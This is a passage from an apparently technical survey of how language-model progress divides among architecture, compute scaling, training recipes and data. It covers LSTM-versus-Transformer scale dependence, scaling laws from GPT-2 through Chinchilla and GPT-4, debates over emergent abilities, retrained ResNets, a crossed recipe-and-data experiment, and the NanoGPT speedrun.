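The Transformer accounts for 72% of the revised total on a logarithmic scale. Adding Chinchilla rebalancing, a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data, brings the share to 88%. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77x with a 60x that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but the 60x is the older translation result. Ho and colleagues' own figure of 7.2x is much lower, probably because their fit attributes the growth in the Transformer's lead to the passage of time.

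A forum essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), illustrates the effect with a hypothetical example. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, and developers adopt it in 2018 and then only scale it up. An estimate like Ho and colleagues' would include another 10x of algorithmic progress over those seven years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

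### Why the lead widens

The revised fits put the exponent at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Once the part of the loss that no model can remove (estimated at 1.9) is subtracted, the remainder is

LSTM: A · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: B · C^(−0.093)

for training compute C. The exponents look similar, but they imply very different costs. To cut the remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5, a Transformer needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27, times as much compute. An LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98, times as much. The gap between them therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, which is how a lead of 7.9x at the first loss becomes 29x at the second.

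To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's is therefore proportional to C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4. The formula for f(C) given earlier describes the same curves in terms of the LSTM's compute, so its exponent is 0.28 and the lead grows by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in LSTM compute.

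With curves like these, the split of progress between architecture and scale depends on which change is counted first, even if every measurement is exact. Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM to a Transformer and uses 1,000 times the compute, and that the Transformer's lead at the starting level is 10x. At the higher level the lead is 10 × 1,000^0.39, or about 146x, so an LSTM would need 146,000 times the original compute to match the final model. If the architecture changes first, it contributes 10x and the extra compute contributes 14,600x. If the compute grows first, it contributes 1,000x and the architecture contributes 146x. The architecture's logarithmic share is 19% in the first case and 42% in the second.

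A laboratory that compared LSTMs with Transformers at 10^15 FLOP would have found a useful 6–8x improvement, with little sign that it would exceed 100x at frontier scale. A safety review based on a small prototype could therefore miss most of a new architecture's eventual effect.

### The distance from the experiments to the frontier

The largest models in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the 6 × N × D approximation. The paper takes 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the level of 2023, about 65,000 times more. Extrapolating the fitted exponents over that range multiplies the Transformer's lead by about 74. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, the multiplier would be 38. Better tuning could easily produce a difference that small, so the totals of 3,360x and 6,930x are rough. Another reason for caution is that the explained total fell by half in the revision, which included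 LSTMs almost twice as large as before.

Tuning is a particular concern because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent. Their experiments may also understate the Transformer's advantage, because they trained on passages of only 128 tokens and the Transformer's direct paths should help more on longer texts. Ho and colleagues mention the same problem with their own data.

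*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a different objection, that the experiments left out techniques that made long contexts practical. Those techniques were probably very important, so an account that explained the whole 22,000x without them would have to be wrong somewhere. The objection applied more to the earlier total, which fell short by a factor of about 3. The revised total falls short by about 6.5x, which leaves more room for long-context methods, data and anything else on the list.

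I think these objections leave the main finding standing.

### Whitfill's correction

The gap may also be smaller than it looks because the 22,000x figure is too high. Whitfill gives a rough estimate of the error by comparing two values of β, the exponent that describes how fast loss falls as data increases. It is about 0.37 in controlled experiments with fixed algorithms, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Ho and colleagues calculate the rate of progress in data efficiency by dividing β_year by β, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high.

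Progress compounds, so applying the ninefold cut in the rate to the whole estimate would reduce it from 22,000x to its ninth root, about 3x over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues measured more than that in their smallest models, so the literal correction is too strong. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Another likely reason is that their preferred equation has no term for irreducible loss, which makes the loss appear to fall more slowly as data grows.

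The direction of the bias is uncertain too. The fit understates progress if laboratories with good data pipelines also have the best algorithms, and overstates it if laboratories that are already ahead see no need for more data. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms deliberately. Gundlach and colleagues did this, but extrapolated from very small models.

### The dispute over future progress

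Two researchers at Forethought disagree about what scale dependence means for a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without any new chips. If past algorithmic gains depended on growing compute, they may be a poor guide to what would happen when compute stays fixed.

Tillman uses earlier results from Gundlach and colleagues, which give a 21,400x efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the same innovations give a gain of only 155x. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and almost all of this slower progress still comes from the switch to Transformers. He adds that the paper may understate the effect of scale, because later studies suggest that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs also grows with scale.

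Tillman does not conclude that future progress must be slow. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, past progress is weaker evidence of whether future progress will be fast or slow. Many improvements that are useless at today's scale might be discovered in an intelligence explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP. Tillman also expects reinforcement learning on language models to depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed for training to reward its successes, but he says the evidence is not conclusive.

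Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the effect is real but probably small. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a ratio r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is high enough, each round of improvement speeds up the next. Scale dependence inflates estimates of r when gains from later growth in compute are counted as algorithmic progress. The size of the error depends on how long compute has grown between the two measurements.

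In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3x. To remove the inflation, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

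On a logarithmic scale, the right one for growth rates, this lowers the estimate by about a quarter, compared with about half in Tillman's calculation. Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Tillman's figures compare every model with an LSTM, so they include the growth of the Transformer's lead long after the switch. A company that compares this year's Transformer with last year's leaves that growth out. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, and a reduction of a quarter would still matter if r were close to the threshold. He asks companies to publish the measurements. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), from the podcast Forethought, also covers a problem that better measurement would not remove, which is that automated researchers with small experiment budgets may be unable to detect improvements that help only at large scale.

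The dispute matters for proposals to limit AI development through compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict algorithms research, because the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Tillman argues that if most past gains depended on rising compute, a cap would stay effective for longer than that figure implies, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. He is more sceptical of AI 2040, a plan that would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. At that scale, even a badly built version of a good new architecture might beat the old one by 100x, and it would be hard to keep people from noticing.

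## GPT-2 to GPT-4: one design at growing scale

After the Transformer replaced recurrent networks, OpenAI kept the design and made it larger in its GPT series, which began in 2018. The early models changed far more in size and data than in design, and OpenAI published enough about them to show what scale alone contributed.

### GPT-2 and the first scaling laws

The original GPT was a Transformer with 117 million parameters. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) kept most of its design for GPT-2, which they described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They moved normalization to the start of each block and added another normalization step near the end. They adjusted the starting weights, enlarged the vocabulary and doubled the context to 1,024 tokens. They trained the model on 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted.

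OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage that is hard to pass without reading the whole passage, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest model to 55%, 60% and 63% for the larger ones, although none had trained on the task. Even the largest model had not yet learned all it could from its training data.

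Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned this kind of pattern into formulas. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss on new text followed three power laws:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters outside the input and output tables, D is the number of training tokens and C is training compute in FLOP, spent as efficiently as possible. Each formula holds when the other resources are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. (The exponent of 0.093 in the previous section is not comparable, because it describes only the part of the loss above an estimated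 floor.)

The network's proportions hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. This supports the convention of counting extra layers as scale, at least for Transformers that are not extremely deep or shallow for their width.

### GPT-3: eight sizes, one recipe

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) states that GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2, except that in alternating layers attention covers only a band of nearby tokens instead of all the earlier text. The context length doubled again, to 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and its training data included 570 GB of filtered web data.

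A comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore mixes the effect of scale with the effects of better data and a small redesign. Brown and colleagues also provided a cleaner comparison by training eight models of different sizes with the same design, each on 300 billion tokens. Only the number of parameters and the compute changed, apart from settings such as the learning rate, which they adjusted for each size.

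These models were tested mainly by few-shot prompting, which puts some solved examples in the prompt and then asks a new question, without changing the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sums of two numbers below 100, and a puzzle that asks for the original word after a random symbol or space has been inserted between its letters.

| Parameters | Training FLOP | Trivia | Two-digit addition | Inserted symbols |
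|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 26.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 42.3 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 71.2 | 100.0 | 67.2 |

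Trivia scores rose with each increase in model size, as one might expect if larger networks simply store more facts. Accuracy on two-digit addition barely improved over the first four sizes, then rose from 12% to 100% over the last three. Brown and colleagues point to a jump between the two largest models on their arithmetic tests, but those two differ 14-fold in compute, a much larger gap than between any other neighboring sizes. The steepest rise in two-digit addition came one step earlier, where accuracy rose 44 points with less than twice the compute.

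Memorization does not explain the arithmetic. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of its three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Some abilities did not emerge at any scale, however. No model could reliably reverse the letters of a word, and the largest succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

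The prompt also had a large effect on scores. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15% with no examples, 73% with one and 56% with the full set. An evaluator who tested it only without examples would have concluded that it could hardly add.

Participants from several fields at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from more parameters and data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). One participant compared the steadiness of the scaling trend to a law of physics.

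### Chinchilla: the same compute, divided differently

Kaplan and colleagues had also concluded from their results that developers should use most of any additional compute to make their models larger, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as only C^0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. OpenAI cited this analysis when it planned GPT-3, and other laboratories followed. By early 2022 the largest models ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but most had still been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

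Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 Transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and estimated the best balance in three ways. One was to fit the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the added loss from training on finite data. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so with compute fixed, a larger network must train on fewer tokens. Loss is then lowest when the same small percentage increase in N or D would reduce it equally, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)).

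The fitted exponents were 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for training data, and the other two methods gave about 0.5 for both. Model size and training data should therefore each grow by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models. To see how a model did on less data, they could read its loss partway through a run, when the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than a short run with a matching schedule would have achieved. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that extra compute should go mainly into model size. Many of their models were also very small, and the best balance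 between size and data shifts slightly with scale.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the compute it had used for an earlier one, Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Layers | 80 | 80 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

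MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing gives an expected score of 25%. BIG-bench is a broad collection of language tasks. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its average MMLU score also beat the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had predicted as the best score for June 2023, more than a year later.

Chinchilla's gain is about the closest example on record of an improvement from reallocating compute alone. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, AdamW, which improved results somewhat, and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix. These are all training changes, so none of the gain can be credited to architecture. DeepMind had only two comparable runs at full scale, but the gain is large and appears across many kinds of test.

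A rule based on training compute would have treated Gopher and Chinchilla as equals, while one based on parameter count would have ranked Gopher, the weaker model, as the greater concern.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It described the model as a Transformer trained to predict the next token and then refined with human feedback, but it did not publish the size, training compute or architectural details. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) still lists these as undisclosed. Nobody outside the company can therefore confirm that GPT-4 is simply a larger GPT-3.

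*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. The essay puts GPT-4 at roughly 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, around 190 times GPT-3's compute. This estimate would be too high if GPT-4 used only part of its network for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do.

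OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does include one result about the role of scale. OpenAI fitted a curve relating loss to compute, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a body of internal code, and the prediction was accurate. So whatever the design was, increasing its compute 10,000-fold reduced the loss about as much as expected. The result doesn't show how much the design had improved since GPT-3, because a better architecture would also have its own smooth curve.

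Meta, by contrast, explained why it chose Llama 3's architecture. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a standard Transformer with minor adaptations. The model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter to process every token. Meta chose this over a mixture-of-experts design to keep training stable, because very large runs can fail partway through and a familiar design lowers that risk.

Meta's developers name data, scale and managing complexity as the keys to a good model. For Llama 3, they used more and better data than before and trained the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This was almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 and, for a model of that size, implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, likewise credits better data and larger scale for most of the improvement. It singles out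 one adaptation, grouped query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values to save memory and speed up answers.

This is the developers' judgement, not the result of an ablation. Llama 3 shows that a competitive model did not need a new architecture in 2024, but Meta did not report a mixture-of-experts model trained with the same data and compute, so we cannot tell from Llama 3 how much a new architecture would have added.

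### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The scaling laws describe a smooth fall in loss, but specific abilities can improve unevenly, as GPT-3's addition scores did. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). In few-shot tests, this means that scores stay at chance level up to a certain scale and then rise well above chance. Wei and colleagues also noted that many abilities improve smoothly with scale, while some get worse and others never rise above chance, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts.

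The same year, Ganguli and colleagues argued that if abilities arrive unpredictably, a harmful one could appear suddenly during scaling. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) contrasts this argument with later doubts about whether the jumps are real.

Those doubts came from Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can create a jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their evidence that performance can leap when researchers count only exactly correct answers, yet rise smoothly when they measure the probability the model gives to each correct token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score z rises smoothly with scale s, as z = a log s + b, and a benchmark records only whether z has passed a threshold τ. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at the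 threshold, even though z has no jump there.

Exact-match scoring has a similar effect. If an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^5. Raising p from 50% to 70% and then 90% raises the score from 3% to 17% and then 59%.

If we apply the same conversion to GPT-3's two-digit sums, treating every answer as three independent digits, the scores in the table imply accuracies per digit of 27%, 34%, 33%, 36%, 45%, 49%, 82% and 100%. The long flat stretch at the start becomes a gradual rise, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but the step from 49% to 82%, for less than double the compute, is still steep. The calculation is crude, since errors in carrying affect neighbouring digits and many answers have only two digits, but it suggests that the metric explains only part of this jump.

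Later work supports this. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which sharp jumps persist on continuous metrics. It also describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next. The researchers measured this improvement through the loss, so a pass mark could not have made it look abrupt.

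The review offers a way to reconcile the two sides by plotting abilities against pretraining loss instead of size. On a hard task, a model performs at chance until its loss falls below a certain level, so the ability can appear quite abruptly even while the loss declines smoothly. This would also explain why parameter counts are a poor guide, since a model like Chinchilla can reach a given loss with far fewer parameters.

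According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers question whether these are separate abilities and attribute them to a predictable improvement in learning from examples in the prompt, together with instruction tuning. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so of these two factors, only learning from examples could explain its scores. This explanation fits the word puzzles well, because the largest model solved 67% of the inserted-symbol puzzles with examples but almost none without them. It fits addition less well, since the same model got 77% of two-digit sums right with no examples.

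A jump that comes from the metric can still matter for a safety review. Someone who wants working attack code gains little from code that is nearly right, so the move from nearly right to right has real consequences even if the underlying skill grew steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that evaluators who track partial success or the probability of correct answers in smaller models may see a dangerous ability developing while its pass rate is still close to zero. But they have to know which ability to look for, and according to the Oxford essay, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had many skills that even their developers discovered only after the public began using them.

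## Old designs retrained with newer recipes and data

The GPT series shows the effect of scaling up one design. Researchers have also kept an old design at a similar size and trained it with current methods. If the old network catches up, part of the improvement credited to newer designs came from their training. Researchers ran this test first on image-recognition models and, in 2026, on language models.

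### ResNets with modern training

ImageNet, the standard test in image recognition, has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy is the percentage of 50,000 other images for which the network's top-ranked category is correct. For years the usual baseline was ResNet, a 2015 convolutional network that introduced the residual blocks used in AlphaGo Zero.

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) argues that papers often introduced a new design together with new training methods, then compared it with a ResNet trained the old way. The team took a 200-layer ResNet and added newer methods one after another.

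| Change, added to all those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original training, 90 passes through the data | 79.0% |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3% |
| 350 passes instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Averaging the weights over recent steps | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing (targets slightly below full certainty) | 80.4% |
| Skipping random layers during training | 80.6% |
| Random distortions of the images | 81.0% |
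| Dropout | 80.7% |
| Weaker penalty on large weights | 82.2% |
| Architecture: reweighting the network's channels | 82.9% |
| Architecture: ResNet-D, a revised way of shrinking the image between stages | 83.4% |

Training changes accounted for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained (73%), and architecture changes for the other 1.2. On a video-recognition test, training changes accounted for 4.0 of 4.8 points (83%). Both splits come from adding the changes in a single order, with architecture last, and a different order could give different shares.

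Two of the steps lowered accuracy at first. Longer training made the network memorize its training images until the later methods limited this. Dropout lowered accuracy until the team weakened the penalty on large weights, a change that raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Someone testing each method alone might have rejected both.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, did the same for the 50-layer ResNet without changing the architecture. The original recipe gave 75.3%, and the version in the PyTorch software library gave 76.1%. Their best recipe reached 80.4%, using 600 passes through the data and nearly seven times the original compute. The extra compute explains some of the gain but not all of it, because the recipe that used the least compute still reached 78.1%. It used 100 passes over smaller images, which by pixel count is a little under 60% of the original compute.

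They then tuned one 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, and trained both networks with both recipes. Most studies test only some of these four combinations. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and applies attention to them, and it has about as many parameters as ResNet-50.

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
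| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

When ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S are trained with the same recipe, the network the recipe was built for scores higher. Comparing each network's best result is fairer, and it puts DeiT-S ahead by 0.5 points. The figures published at the time, 79.8% for DeiT-S and 76.1% for the PyTorch ResNet-50, would have suggested a lead of 3.7 points.

ResNet-50-D's lead over the plain ResNet-50 shrank in the same way. Its published accuracy was 79.3%, 3.2 points above the PyTorch ResNet-50, but its developers had also improved the training. When Wightman and colleagues trained both networks with their best recipe, the lead was 0.3 points. They had tuned that recipe for the plain network, so 0.3 points may slightly understate the benefit of the redesign.

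Differences this small are close to the random variation between training runs. The team repeated one ResNet-50 recipe with 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the images. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On a second set of test images, the transformer scored higher or nearly the same with either recipe, so the reversal in the table also depends on the choice of test images.

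### Convolutional networks and transformers at equal compute

A common reply was that convolutional networks might compete with vision transformers on ImageNet but would fall behind with web-scale data. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested this with NFNets, convolutional networks published at about the same time as the first vision transformers. The researchers kept the design unchanged, pretrained it on about 4 billion labelled images and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The compute figures for the transformers are the researchers' estimates for the same type of chip.

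| Network | Type | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Without the extra images, the best published NFNet had scored 86.8%. So more data and compute added about 3.5 points without any change to the networks' design, while replacing convolution with attention added almost nothing.

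The transformer scores come from other papers that used slightly different training images, and NFNets lose some of their speed on other chips. No one trained an NFNet with as much compute as the largest transformer. Still, the NFNets' loss fell along a straight line on a logarithmic plot as compute grew, with no sign of the growing lag that Gundlach and colleagues found in LSTMs. Convolutional networks already process a whole image in parallel, so they never had the LSTM's main handicap, which may be why attention helped less here.

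### Seven years of language-model recipes and data

Patel and Han (2026) ran the crossed experiment for language models in a study published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a classifier trained to predict which documents will improve a model.

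The researchers trained models from scratch on compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and at each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text. Every run used the same tokenizer, context length and batch size. They tuned the learning rate for the older recipes and used Ai2's published settings for OLMo-2.

Patel and Han could not compare the models by loss, because models trained on different text are good at predicting different text. Instead, they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated compute-equivalent gains from the scores. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12.0x and newer model recipes gave 3.7x. A model trained on the 2025 text therefore needed about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to do as well as one trained on the 2019 text with 10^19. A rule based on training compute would place these two models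 more than a factor of ten apart.

Patel and Han summarize the result as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models. That number is 12.0 divided by 3.7, a ratio of two multipliers, and it overstates how lopsided the split is. Logarithmic shares give a fairer picture:

data's share = log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) = 66%.

Data accounts for about two thirds and model recipes for about one third. If data had given a 100x gain and models 50x, data's gain would have been twice as large, but their shares on a log scale would have been nearly equal, at 54% and 46%.

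Architecture's own share is less than a third. The "model" side includes changes to the network, such as new ways of encoding positions, new activation functions and rearranged normalization. But it also includes training changes, such as better optimizers, learning-rate schedules and starting weights, and the study did not separate the two groups. The comparison also starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest redesign in the history of language models.

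### Why the gains do not multiply

If the two gains were fully independent, using the 2025 recipe and the 2025 text together would give 12.0 × 3.7, or 44x. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. The range within one standard deviation is 11x to 20x, well below 44x.

The gain credited to the recipe or the data depends on which is changed first. If both single gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and data, the newer recipe gives a 3.7x gain when it is added first but only 1.25x (15/12) when the newer data is already in place. Data's share of the combined gain, on a log scale, is 52% when it is added second and 92% when it is added first, with a Shapley average of 72%. Two thirds is a fair summary of data's share, but the range is wide.

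Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted an equation in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points to the score. The equation explained 88% of the variation. This result covers scores at one budget, averaged over the whole grid, so the compute savings from combining the newest recipe and collection can still fall well short of the product of their separate savings. Patel and Han also ran each combination only once, so some of the remaining 12% is noise.

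Some of the older entries also gave unexpected results. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but worse at the largest. The GPT-3 recipe was unstable on one dataset. The Pile, a dataset drawn from 22 sources including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, gave worse results than the older OpenWebText.

The Pile's low score reflects the benchmark as much as the text, because OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English, and patents and code do little to help a model answer those. A coding test would probably have ranked the collections differently, so 12.0x is the gain at answering easy questions in English. Patel and Han also think the true uncertainty about model recipes is larger than their error bars, because they could tune few settings besides the learning rate. This is a serious reservation, given what Wightman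 and colleagues found with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

### The NanoGPT speedrun: progress on fixed data

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is a public contest that measures gains from changes other than the training data. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The starting point was a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the network, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of tokens, and they must submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

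The first modded nanoGPT record was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, and the time was down to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), 31 times faster (METR, 2026). By May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a run of 81.2 seconds.

METR used an AI coding assistant to classify each record by the origin of its idea. Methods taken directly from existing papers or software contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and inventions made for the contest 1.6x. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate in depth contributed about 21x of the 31x. Most of the inventions came in the later records, but the most influential one, the Muon optimizer, came early. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later used it.

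As for kinds of change, METR found that architecture dominated the early records, attention and parallel computing the middle ones, and optimizers and low-level code grew more important later. Jordan's log gives the time after each of the first 21 records, which together made training 15.3 times faster, and that allows a rough sorting:

| What the record changed | Records | Combined speedup | Logarithmic share |
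|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 4 | 1.3x | 10% |
| Training method only | 4 | 1.6x | 16% |
| Software or number format only | 3 | 1.3x | 10% |
| Several kinds at once | 9 | 5.7x | 64% |

Most of the progress came from records that combined several changes. The fifth record, for example, cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes with a new activation function, a new normalization step inside attention and different starting weights, and the log has no separate timing for each.

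Architecture's share of the early speedup could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 74%. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used an AI model to assign each record to the one category that fitted it best, and architecture was the largest category. "Architecture" there covers activation functions, extra connections and similar details, but no change as large as the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

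Almost all of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic. Gundlach estimates that running the operations faster contributed only about 1.1x over the whole contest. The three software records in the table together gave a larger speedup than that, so other changes probably made somewhat less efficient use of the hardware.

By 2026 the recipe was hard to improve. djdumpling and two classmates tried about two dozen changes to the optimizer, schedule and network, and most made the results worse. Several new optimizers rely on running averages that take more steps to build up than the run has. A network with narrower middle layers finished about 13 seconds sooner but missed the target loss by 0.04.

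The change that worked removes the part of each attention output that repeats what the token already carries. An adjustable number for each of the 36 attention heads sets how much to remove. This lowered the loss enough to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps, saving about 0.6 seconds. djdumpling concludes that replacing a part is harder than adding one, because the replacement has to outperform something people have tuned for months. Testing a different architecture in a mature recipe is therefore a poor way to find out what it could do with equal tuning.

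### How much is better data worth?

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argued that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, a year before Patel and Han tested the claim. Beren also saw signs that architecture and optimizers were starting to matter more. Epoch AI also thinks better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

Gundlach is more doubtful. OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 needed perhaps ten times as many tokens as a modern copy to reach the same score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely ending to a passage. The copy was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational text. But GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text many times, and OpenAI did not yet know the best balance between model size and data. Allowing for both, Gundlach puts the gain from text quality at 2–4x and concludes that much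 of the rest came from using data better. The estimate relies on uncertain reports of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

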